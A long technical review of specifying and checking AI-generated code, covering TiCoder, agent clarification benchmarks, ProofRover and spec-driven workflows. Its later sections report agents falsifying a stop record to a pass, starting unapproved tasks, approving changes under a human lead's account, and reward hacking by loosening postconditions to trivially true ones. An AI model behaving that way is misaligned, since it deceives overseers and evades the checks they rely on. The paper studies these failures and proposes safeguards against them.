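The formula at the start of this section gives the effect of these reductions on the probability that two agreeing specifications are right. In direct generation, about a third of translations were correct on HumanEval+ and a little under a fifth on LiveCodeBench. With $p = 1/3$ for HumanEval+, the fall from 25.2% to 21.9% raises the probability from 50% to 53%. With $p = 1/5$ for LiveCodeBench, the fall from 10.1% to 5.7% raises it from 38% to 52%. The second language therefore makes a real difference on LiveCodeBench's harder problems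 but hardly any on HumanEval+.

The older experiments gave little reason to expect much more. Knight and Leveson's programmers were different people with different training, and half of their faults were still shared. In contrapuntal languages, the same model writes both versions, using fragments of the same seeds. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which one person wrote a specification in three languages, and they call its independence "syntactic only". They also describe a stronger arrangement, by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, in which two independently written formal specifications had to be consistent before anyone wrote the program.

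Of the 216 failures that Dai and colleagues analysed, 38.9% were wrong specifications that the method had accepted. In most of these cases, none of the seeds was correct. The model's wrong readings also tended to be less varied than on other tasks without a correct seed. A misreading that the model makes almost every time still appears when the language changes. The other 61.1% were missed opportunities, such as malformed specifications, comparisons that the solver could not finish, and languages with no matching pair.

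Dai and colleagues also tested languages that were each made from a different half of the seeds, without requiring that the two differ in structure or that both be able to express every seed. The pooled share of correct specifications fell by 15% in relative terms, and the average per task fell by 34.5%. This suggests that two arbitrary languages are not enough, but because the experiment dropped both requirements together, it does not show which matters more.

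### When the two languages disagree

Disagreement between the languages can be more informative than agreement. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word ("cab" is a rotation of "abc"). The description doesn't specify the correct result when the word to look for is empty. By the usual convention, an empty word occurs in every word, so the result is true. But an empty word has no letters to rotate, so a program that tries each rotation in turn might have nothing to check and return false.

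Qwen3.6-Flash, in thinking mode, produced 22 well-formed translations in ordinary logic. The largest group, of thirteen, gave the answer true. A group of two gave the answer false, and the other seven each differed in meaning from all the rest. A vote would have accepted "true", which is also the benchmark's answer, without drawing attention to the empty word.

| Language | "True" reading | "False" reading | Other translations |
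|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| First contrapuntal language | Not the main reading | 8 | 2, each with a different meaning |
| Second contrapuntal language | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the second contrapuntal language, all ten translations agreed. A check for ambiguity that used only this language would have measured an entropy of zero and asked nothing. In the first, eight out of ten agreed on the opposite answer. The model was consistent within each language, and only the comparison showed that its reading depended on the notation. (A comparison of the two largest groups in ordinary logic, as in Kiro, could also have found the question, but from only two dissenting translations.)

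Dai and colleagues noticed this case while inspecting their results by hand, and they do not determine how often such a disagreement points to a real ambiguity. An earlier study listed HumanEval/154 among 20 tasks that every model it tested classified as ambiguous. The task's author could settle the disagreement over HumanEval/154 by saying whether "abc" contains the empty word, but more translations would not show which answer is right.

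## Asking the author about concrete cases

Most people could quickly say whether "abc" should count as containing an empty word, but approving a formula that settles the matter for every pair of words is much harder. Even expert reviewers missed the one-way arrow in the common-elements specification. If somebody had asked them whether [4] is an acceptable result for the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], they would almost certainly have said no, and so exposed the fault without needing any knowledge of logic.

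However, each answer settles only one case. An author may be willing to answer five questions but not five hundred, so a tool has to choose its cases well.

### How TiCoder chooses a question

TiCoder generates several programs from a request and asks the user about a case where they behave differently. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, a 2022 paper, tested the idea with simulated answers. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, later tried it on people. The procedure has six steps:

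1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It selects the test that splits the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", which means that the program should never receive this input.
5. TiCoder discards every candidate that conflicts with the answer, then returns to step 3 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.
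6. It shows the remaining candidates, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass, along with the tests that the user approved.

Lahiri's request to remove the duplicates from a list, which has two plausible readings, shows how this works. Suppose the model writes eight candidates:

| Number of candidates | What they do | Result for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Result for [3, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keep the first copy of each number | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [3, 1] |
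| 1 | Keep one copy of each number and sort them | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 3] |
| 4 | Drop every repeated number entirely | [1, 3, 4] | [3, 1] |

For a test $t$, let $G_t^+$ be the set of candidates that pass and $G_t^-$ the set that fail. TiCoder gives the test the score

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

or 0 if both sets are empty. The question "Should [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] give [1, 3, 4]?" splits the candidates 4 to 4 and scores 1. The question "Should [3, 1] give [3, 1]?" splits them 7 to 1 and scores 1/7.

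The even split eliminates four candidates whatever the user answers. If each candidate is equally likely to be the right one, the uneven split eliminates one candidate seven times out of eight and seven candidates the remaining time, an average of 1.75. The even question provides 1 bit of information on average, and the uneven one 0.54 bits. If all eight candidates behaved differently, three even splits would identify the right one, while eliminating them one at a time could take seven questions.

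If the author answers "yes" to the even question, the four candidates that drop repeated numbers remain. They agree on both inputs, so TiCoder asks nothing more about either input. If the author answers "no", the other four remain, and the question about [3, 1] now splits them 3 to 1. TiCoder therefore asks about sorting only if the answer can still affect the choice of program.

A "no" from the user rules out only the output shown. In another of Lahiri's examples, the user wants the elements that two lists share and rejects the output [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. Lahiri takes this to mean that the result should have no duplicates, but a program that returned an empty list would also be consistent with the answer. A variant of TiCoder therefore has the user supply the correct output after a "no", which also eliminates every candidate that returns something else.

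The score can also favour a useless question because it ignores programs that crash. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a function whose reference version divides by zero when the list is empty. The top-ranked test asked for the result on an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73. But the right answer was "undefined", which eliminated none of the candidates.

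### The user study

Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 participants to evaluate AI-generated code. The study lists six people from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri describes them as professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. One assistant showed five programs, at most one of them correct. Another began by asking two yes-or-no questions about test cases and removing the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third asked for the expected output of the same tests instead. Participants then had to identify the correct program or say that there was none.

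| Measure | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | Supplying the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, while the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced participants' self-rated mental load. The differences in time were not significant, so answering the questions did not noticeably slow people down.

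Having fewer programs to read explains only part of the improvement. Participants who answered correctly still had three or four programs to choose from, so a random guess would have been right 25–33% of the time instead of 20%. The examples in the test questions probably also helped them understand the task. One task asked for the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence". A participant without test questions had no example to point to, and struggled to ask what this meant until they made up a list of numbers.

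The study is encouraging but small, with about 15 attempts per assistant. Fakhoury and colleagues selected tests that would eliminate at least one faulty program, which a real system can't guarantee. The participants worked from task descriptions written by others, so the study measured how well people recognise code that fits a description, not how well they express their own intent. The programs were single functions, and the faulty ones came from GPT-3.5, which is much older than current coding agents.

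### How much the answers can add

To test TiCoder on more tasks, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference program that always answers correctly. The table gives the percentage of tasks where the top-ranked program was correct when this simulated user answered only yes, no or undefined.

| Model and task set | No questions | One question | Five questions | A correct program among 100 candidates |
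|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| CodeGen-6B, HumanEval | 11.4 | 15.3 | 29.6 | 43.6 |

For GPT-4, the first question brought most of the improvement. The last column is a ceiling because TiCoder only selects among the original 100 candidates. If none of them matches the author's intent, it can't return one that does.

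The abstract reports an average improvement of about 46 percentage points within five interactions. In the detailed results, the best-performing version, in which the user supplies outputs, averages an improvement of only 33.5 points across the 14 combinations of model and task set. Real users make mistakes, so their improvement would be smaller still.

Running the generated programs against approved tests also helps. When Fakhoury and colleagues put all of MBPP's validation tests in GPT-4's prompt, its first program was correct 80.9% of the time, slightly less often than after a single TiCoder question. A model can still write a program that fails a test in its prompt, but TiCoder eliminates any program that fails an approved test.

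### Whether coding agents ask

Coding agents usually ask in ordinary language, and they first have to notice that something is missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as code and error messages. Agents received either the full or the shortened report and could question a simulated user who had the full one. Some instructions only allowed questions, while others said that asking was critical to success. The table gives the percentage of shortened reports on which an agent failed to ask, and the percentage of full reports on which it asked unnecessarily.

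| Model | Failed to ask, when allowed | Failed to ask, when urged | Asked needlessly, when allowed | Asked needlessly, when urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 94 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 6 | 46 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When their instructions didn't mention asking questions, the models almost never asked any. Stronger encouragement to ask helped Claude Sonnet 4, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder, which does about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the standard version of these tasks, never asked.

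In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. This raised the number of solved problems by up to 74% compared with the shortened reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full reports, and Llama reached 54%. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about behaviour. Qwen asked six, including some it could have answered from the code. DeepSeek's questions were often too technical to expect the person who reported the problem to know the answer.

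The benefit may be smaller in practice. The shortened reports omitted more technical detail than real vague reports usually do, and a simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 100 software tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who had the complete requirements. It passed a task only if the finished software passed every acceptance test. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two inexpensive models passed under each of four arrangements.

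| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions during coding too | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 26 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 13 | 71 |

For Luna, asking questions before coding closed 62% of the gap between coding without questions and coding from complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, it closed 52%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that asked before coding, passed 67%.

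Surprisingly, agents produced much worse results when they could ask questions throughout the work. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. This is plausible, since these agents also understood the requirements less well in a separate test. But the result comes from two inexpensive models and one way of organising the work, so it doesn't show that developers should refuse questions once coding has begun.

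The agents also stopped asking too early. In typical conversations, they had obtained full information on only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, even though they had explicit instructions to clarify critical details. The experiment therefore does not show how often current agents ask without such instructions.

*CONTRA*, a method published in October 2026, addresses this problem by looking for many possible questions and keeping those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. The principle is close to TiCoder's, but CONTRA applies it to questions in ordinary language. With a limit of five questions per task, CONTRA identified the necessary questions more accurately than three alternatives, including letting the model decide when to ask. This result is about the choice of questions, not the quality of the finished software.

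### Formal queries that read like English

Some requests are hard to settle with examples. If an author wants the Python package numpy installed on a server, a test might check that the command `import numpy` works, but the command can also succeed because the current folder contains a file called `numpy.py`. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, therefore return to asking the user to approve a formal statement, but one that reads almost like English.

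Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. For a request to move a file, the formal query is:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

Each word has an exact meaning. For example, "remote" means the computer that Ansible configures, not the controller that sends it commands. After the user confirms the query, Astrogator checks whether a generated program satisfies it.

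The query leaves out technical details that the user may not know. On Debian, for example, the numpy package is called `python3-numpy`, but the user writes only `numpy` in the query, and Astrogator looks up the package name in a knowledge base. Other details remain open, such as whether a program that downloads code with git may install git first. In the proposed full system, the user would see the assumptions made about these details and accept or reject them.

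On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well it checks programs against queries. Councilman and colleagues don't address how to generate the queries, and their evaluation accepted any program that satisfied its query without asking anyone about the assumptions. It also didn't measure how often users would approve a wrong query. A query that resembles the original request is easy to read, but a user could skim it and miss "controller" where it should say "remote". A concrete question could help too, such as "After this runs, will the copy be on your own machine or on the server?"

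### Wrong answers and undecided authors

One task in the TiCoder study called for a program that finds the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Every participant whose assistant proposed 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it. Yes-or-no questions are therefore easier to answer, but they may lead people towards the output the assistant proposes.

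TiCoder treats every answer as certain, so one mistake can eliminate all the correct programs. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, the chance of getting five right is 77%. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about. A tool could also ask about the same distinction again with different numbers. An author who says that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4] but that [5, 5, 7] should give [5, 7] either made a mistake or has a more complicated rule in mind. If the tool ranked programs that conflict with an answer lower instead of deleting them, mistakes would be easier to undo.

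An author may not have decided what the code should do, which is different from making a mistake. Someone asked whether removing duplicates should preserve the order of a list may never have thought about it and may pick "yes" to move on. TiCoder then keeps the approved test, and later developers could mistake it for a firm requirement. TiCoder's "undefined" answer is for inputs that should never occur, not for open decisions. A separate answer such as "undecided" or "either is fine" would avoid this problem.

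Some requirements also emerge late. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, an average of 31% of the requirements missing from the original request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. The timing alone doesn't show whether the client had only just thought of them or nobody had asked earlier.

### Cases nobody asks about

TiCoder can generate a useful question only if at least two candidates behave differently, just as Kiro's two-option questions require competing translations. If all eight candidates for removing duplicates had kept one copy of each number, an author who wanted [1, 3, 4] would never have seen a question about that result.

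Councilman and colleagues found a case of this. In Ansible, the instruction "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" can mean copying within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or from the remote computer to the controller. They meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote only programs that copied the file from the controller. Comparing those programs would not have revealed the misreading, though a user could notice it by seeing "from controller" in Astrogator's query.

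An open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" might uncover a requirement that nobody has considered, but some benchmarks give agents little reason to ask one. In *HiL-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, people remove three to five pieces of information from each task, and the agent gets a piece back only if it asks about that piece directly. A real author may volunteer more than the agent asks for. An agent can also ask about common omissions, such as how to handle empty inputs, permissions and failures, even when all its candidate programs behave the same way in those cases.

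### Letting a model answer for the author

Having another model answer the agent's questions avoids interrupting people, but it can introduce errors even under favourable conditions. In the Upwork experiment, the simulated client was GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the complete requirements, and a supervisor running on the same model reviewed its replies before the agent saw them. The supervisor sent back the replies to 561 of 4,418 questions. About 300 of those 561 drafts were wrong, or 7% of all the replies. About 42 of them were still wrong after revision, and the revision introduced errors into about 16 replies that had been right. The real number of errors may be higher, because these figures cover only the replies that the supervisor sent back.

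In ordinary development, the model has no complete requirements to consult. If the author has never said whether repeated numbers should disappear entirely, the model can only guess, and it may guess the same way as the model that wrote the code. Any of the six models that misread the request to copy a file could well have confirmed the misreading if asked to answer for the user. TiCoder would then eliminate the programs the author wanted and keep the model's guess as an approved test.

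A model can still save the author time when the answer is already written down, for example in an earlier decision or a company standard, especially if it quotes the passage for the author to check. If the model finds no such record, it should mark its answer as an assumption and leave the question open for the author.

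## What building and maintaining the software reveals about the specification

Some questions about a specification come up only when somebody builds the software or changes it later. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *Verus-SpecGym*) gives the example of a specification that ends a user's session after 30 minutes and code that ends it after 60. A test fails in the same way whether the agent ignored the specification, which makes the code wrong, or the team later decided on 60 minutes and never updated the text, which makes the specification wrong.

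The test or the proof can also be at fault, so a failure has at least four possible causes.

| What is wrong | Example | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The code | The agent used 60 although the team wants 30 | The code |
| The specification | The team now wants 60, but the text still has 30 | The specification |
| The test | The test confuses seconds with minutes | The test |
| The proof | The code is right, but the verifier needs a loop invariant that nobody has supplied | The proof |

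When code and a new specification disagree, the specification is often wrong. In *Code-Specify-Test-Debug-Prove*, Aamer, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification for the existing memory allocator in pKVM, a Google program that keeps Android's kernel and virtual machines out of each other's memory. The allocator hands out pieces of memory. Their tool Fulminate turns the specification into checks that run with the code and stop it at the first violation. Running small test programs with these checks exposed more than 20 mistakes in the specification, such as reversed conditions and off-by-one limits.

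One mistake was in the specification of a function that splits a new block of memory from an existing one. The specification listed the memory that the function may use but left out a pointer in the next block, which the function has to update. When the function correctly updated this pointer, the program stopped because the address was not on the list. After the specification was corrected, a second tool, Darcy, used a solver to generate more inputs. It soon produced a case where the new block started at address 0, far outside the allocator's memory, because the precondition had an upper limit for the address but no lower one.

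The same work exposed four bugs in the allocator's code, two during testing and two while the team was refining and proving the specification. In one, a request for zero bytes returned a usable pointer. Whether that is a bug depends on what the allocator is supposed to do. Aamer and colleagues thought it conflicted with C's conventions, and pKVM's developers agreed and changed the code.

Running the code finds only the mistakes that a test triggers. For a later experiment, Aamer and colleagues collected 24 specification mistakes from their records, 12 found with Fulminate and 12 through failed proofs. With its default settings, Darcy found 15 of them within its first 10 to 20 inputs. The checks are fast enough for testing the whole system but too slow for the version that runs on phones. They also miss any mistake that the code and the specification share, as do the mutation searches that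 rely on finished code.

### Repairing program, specification and tests together

Aamer and colleagues decided by hand whether to correct the code or the specification. In *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models*, Mirchev, Costea and colleagues (2024) automate part of this decision. Their system, ProofRover, uses a language model to write a Dafny program and a specification from the same request. The tests can come from the model or from the developer. ProofRover then changes the program, the specification or the tests as needed until all three agree.

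Their example is a request to find the first odd value in an array. The model's program returns the position of that value, or -1 if there is none. The model also wrote two postconditions, in which `odd` stands for the returned position:

```
ensures arr[odd] % 2 != 0
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < odd ==> arr[i] % 2 == 0
```

The first line requires an odd number at the returned position, and the second requires all earlier numbers to be even. The proof fails because the program sometimes returns -1, and an array has no position -1.

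ProofRover works on such a failure in four steps:

1. It splits the proof into small statements and marks as "hard" those on which the program and the specification agree. Dafny's safety rules, such as never reading outside an array, are also hard, and so is anything the developer has marked as trusted.
2. It marks the remaining statements as "soft", which means that it may change them.
3. It ranks the soft statements, starting with those that conflict with the most hard ones, and asks a language model to repair the top one.
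4. It runs the verifier again and repeats the process until the proof succeeds or it reaches a limit.

Here the first postcondition conflicts with the rule against reading outside the array, so ProofRover restricts it to real positions:

```
ensures 0 <= odd < arr.Length ==> arr[odd] % 2 != 0
```

The second line gets the same restriction, and the proof succeeds. But the specification is now too loose, because a program that always returns -1 satisfies both lines. Mirchev and colleagues point out that replacing both lines with "true" would also have made the proof succeed.

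Tests make up for this. One test in the example requires a result of at least 0 for [2, 3, 4]. Dafny can't prove this from a specification that allows -1, so the repair has to continue. A second test requires -1 for [2, 2, 4], so ProofRover adds a line requiring -1 when every number is even. If a developer marks a test as trusted and it contradicts the program, ProofRover also changes the program.

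Mirchev and colleagues tested ProofRover on Dafny programs that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had written for an earlier study. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the repairs, each at three levels of randomness, and compared ProofRover with two simpler methods that ask the model to correct the errors. The table gives the average number of successful repairs across the six combinations of model and randomness level.

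| What had to agree | Cases | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | ProofRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and specification | 60 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| Program, specification and tests | 253 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 75.8 |

The averages in the first row come from the paper's individual results and differ from the averages it prints (12.8, 17.3 and 22.2). ProofRover clearly helped in the first task but hardly at all in the second, and it took two to four times as long as the short prompt. Both models are now old, and a newer one might need less help.

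Mirchev and colleagues measured how loose the specifications were using Lahiri's score, the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects. Making the program and the specification agree raised the average score only from 0.48 to 0.51. In the cases with tests, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.88, though 0.88 may be too high, since the paper doesn't mention keeping separate tests for the scoring.

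The program, the specification and the tests can all agree and still miss the intent. In the example, the request was for the first odd value, but all three treat the result as a position. An author who wanted 3 from [2, 3, 4] would get 1. The test that checks for a result of at least 0 passes with either answer, so it would not expose the misreading.

ProofRover translates the final specification back into plain language, so the author has one more chance to notice a misreading. Mirchev and colleagues found that a model wrote more verifiable programs from these descriptions than from the original requests, which suggests that the descriptions are clearer. The researchers didn't test whether authors notice misreadings when they read the descriptions.

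### Comparing recorded behaviour with a model

A single input and output reveal little about a system that runs on many computers, because most faults depend on the order in which messages arrive. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes trace validation, which compares a log of events with a model of the system. The program logs selected events while it runs, and an engineer writes a trace specification that connects the log entries to steps in the TLA+ model. The checker TLC then searches for a sequence of steps that the model allows and that fits the log. The log can omit some values, because TLC searches for values that would fit.

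If no sequence fits, the program does not match the model. If one fits, the model allows that run, but other runs could still violate it, so the method gives no formal guarantee. The method also can't detect a model that is too loose, because such a model also accepts logs from faulty programs.

Microsoft used trace validation on its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a platform for secure applications that run on several computers. These computers must agree on which entries in a shared record are final, and the consensus specification describes how. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports 107 changes to this specification during the work and 88 to the trace specification. These figures count edits, so they don't show how many mistakes the original specification contained.

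The work also exposed a serious safety bug in which a negative reply from another computer could make the system declare entries final too early. Kuppe's talk about the same case, *Validating System Executions With The TLA+ Tools*, lists a second safety bug, caused by using one message field for two purposes. CCF's tests had passed despite such bugs. A formal methods specialist found the first bug, but the system's own engineers found the second, which suggests that the method was useful to non-specialists.

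When a log doesn't fit the model, Kuppe says engineers can correct the code, add the missing detail to the specification, or leave the specification abstract and document the difference in the trace specification. With the last option, an engineer could excuse a real bug as a harmless difference.

Checking a log can take a long time because there may be many ways to fill in what it omits. One log took about an hour when TLC explored all the possibilities side by side, and less than a second when it followed one possibility as far as it could before trying another. The faster search works because one matching sequence is enough to show that the log is consistent with the specification.

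A small specification is easier to keep consistent with the code than a large one. An engineer writing on the blog of the database company MongoDB warns against describing a whole system in one specification. The result is almost as hard to understand as the code and has too many states for TLC to check, so whoever writes it tends to give up. The engineer recommends writing several small specifications, each for one aspect of the system, and changing them together with the code.

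### How specifications go out of date

Most projects have no formal model to compare with a log. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues studied how teams work with plain-language specifications. They analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and examined 266 active public repositories. The interviewees were volunteers, and two tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, account for 89% of the files. The study is therefore better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

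Review was a major cost. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as prompting the agent directly, and took about twice as long. Many practitioners accepted the extra planning because they expected less rework later. But long specifications written by agents were tiring to read, and most of the tool users read them only in part or had another agent review them. Those who read everything usually worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In the public repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to lines of a specification. (People may have discussed the text elsewhere.)

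Agarwal and colleagues distinguish implementation drift, in which the agent departs from the specification while writing the code, from spec decay, in which later code changes leave the specification out of date. Small changes are a likely cause of decay because they can affect behaviour that several older specifications describe, yet most practitioners skipped the specification for small tasks. One interviewee said that an urgent repair leaves no time for it.

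Specifications probably go out of date more easily when they include technical detail. A language model classified a sample of 1,000 specification files, and an estimated 77.6% described how to build the software as well as what it should do. Three quarters of these named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. These details can change when a developer reorganises the code, even if users notice no difference.

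The repositories can't show how many specifications are out of date. 81.5% of the files had only one recorded commit, but many of these were records of finished changes, which nobody is supposed to update. The commit count also omits edits made before a file moved to a new folder, and OpenSpec moves the record of every finished change.

An outdated file can mislead an agent as well as a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which coding agents found an old instruction file that conflicted with the existing code. When no sentence corrected the file, the agents followed it in 90.1% of their choices. Instruction files usually cover coding conventions, but an agent that trusted an old specification as much could change the session limit back to 30 minutes.

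Teams mostly compare the code with the specification when they complete a change. OpenSpec, for example, has a command that compares the new code with that change's specification. This can reveal drift, but a later change can break an older requirement without failing any test. Some interviewees therefore built their own regular checks. These were expensive, and those that relied on agents were unreliable. One interviewee's verification command worked about half the time. An agent may also accept code because it fits one reading of an ambiguous requirement.

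Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools detect code changes that affect specifications and draft updates to those specifications from the developers' requests and the changed code. A person would then confirm each update, because comparing the code with the specification cannot show which one the team wants to keep.

### What a gated workflow caught

Stopping the agent at fixed points can catch mistakes earlier. Abdo and Brom built such a workflow for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent writes a record of the author's decision, then a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the author must approve each document before the agent continues. Before each approval, a separate agent checks the document against a fixed list of defects. Other agents then carry out the tasks, and each task lists the files the agent may change.

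Abdo and Brom examined all nine features on which they had used the final version. The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks, and five of the nine features were finished. Reports from the reviewing agents survive for four of the seven projects. The table shows the blocking findings from these reports, which the agent had to correct before showing the document to the author.

| Document or stage | Reports | Blocking findings | First reviews with a blocking finding |
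|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the decision | 8 | 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Specification | 37 | 35 | 4 of 4 |
| Plan | 32 | 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Task list | 27 | 18 | 4 of 4 |
| Execution | 6 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Archiving | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Almost half of the 75 blocking findings concerned specifications. The most common problems were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. In eight findings, the specification left out a decision the author had made, and in six it settled a question the author hadn't decided. These last two problems directly concern intent, and the reviewing agent could find them because it could compare the text with the author's decisions. Nobody checked how many of the findings were real defects, and the paper doesn't report how many problems the authors caught themselves.

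After each group of tasks, the main agent had to check whether any file had changed without permission, and stop if one had. It recorded 247 checks, reported undeclared changes in 11 and stopped in four. In most of the 11, the changes came from a program that synchronises files or from requests the authors made during the work. But in one case, the agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the stop stayed on record, but the agent continued anyway.

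A vague message from the authors caused another failure. They had asked the agent to redo some changes, but it took this as permission to replace the figures in a book and added four tasks to a list they had already approved. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the additions, but the main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking.

The reviewing agent was also less independent than the design intended. Of 81 recorded review requests, 39 included comments from the main agent, such as claims that it had already corrected earlier problems. It is unclear how much this matters. In an experiment by Song that Abdo and Brom cite, a reviewer in a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the old session. But its results did not differ significantly from those of a single review in the old session or of a reviewer that had the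 context.

Abdo and Brom have a large stake in the results. They designed the workflow and were its only users, and one of the nine features was writing the paper. Claude Code both wrote and analysed the logs. Five of the features produced books, a research dossier or a paper instead of software. The study had no comparison without the gates, so it can't show that the gates improved anything. The failures it reports are more convincing, since Abdo and Brom had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

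### Who may change the specification

An agent that can edit the specification can easily pass a difficult check by making the specification require less. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system obtains a good score without doing the intended work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports it in verified code generation, where one of the models' cheating strategies was to replace a postcondition with one that is always true, which makes the proof trivial.

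Training can encourage related behaviour. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model received rewards when Dafny accepted its answers. Closer analysis of the promising first results showed that the model was exploiting holes in the problems instead of learning to verify programs. A model can also change the program instead of the specification. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model that was supposed to add only proof annotations also changed a variable's starting value.

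These cases show that the problem is real, but not how often an agent would loosen a specification in ordinary development. Loosening can also happen without any attempt to cheat. For example, ProofRover's restriction to real positions was a sensible correction, but it allowed a program that always returns -1.

Some crude ways of cheating the verifier are easy to detect. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a system called AxDafny that checks for missing postconditions, trivially true postconditions, and commands that make the verifier skip a proof. A language model then looks for other ways of cheating, but subtler changes to the specification need stronger safeguards.

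**Separate approval.** The agent can propose a change to the specification, but a person has to accept it. This works only if the agent cannot approve the change itself. Abdo and Brom's workflow mostly relied on instructions, which the main agent sometimes ignored. They also cite Manji's study of a financial technology company that required someone other than the author to approve every change. In 71 of 263 cases, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. An agent should therefore have its own account, without permission to approve changes to the specification.

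Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a related rule in a workflow at the software company Salesforce. An agent acting as a judge can change a check's verdict from pass to fail, but not from fail to pass. A team could apply a similar rule to specifications by requiring a specification's author to approve any change that loosens it.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show the author exactly how the acceptance criteria have changed. If an agent shortens "users can delete only their own comments" to "users can delete comments", the missing words are easy to overlook in a long document but obvious in a comparison of the two versions. When only the annotations should change, software can do the comparison. *DafnyPro* removes the new annotations from the model's answer and checks that the rest is identical to the original program.

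**Proof that the new version is at least as strict.** For formal specifications, a solver can try to prove that a change has loosened nothing. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of training models to write Dafny specifications, considers a specification at least as strong as another if its precondition is the same or weaker and its postcondition is the same or stronger. Let $P$ be the precondition and $Q$ the postcondition, for input $x$ and output $y$. The solver has to prove two statements for all values:

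$$P_{\text{old}}(x) \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}}(x)$$

$$P_{\text{old}}(x) \wedge Q_{\text{new}}(x, y) \Rightarrow Q_{\text{old}}(x, y)$$

The first statement ensures that the new specification still covers every input the old one covered. The second ensures that, for those inputs, it accepts no output that the old one rejected. Any program that meets the new specification then also meets the old one.

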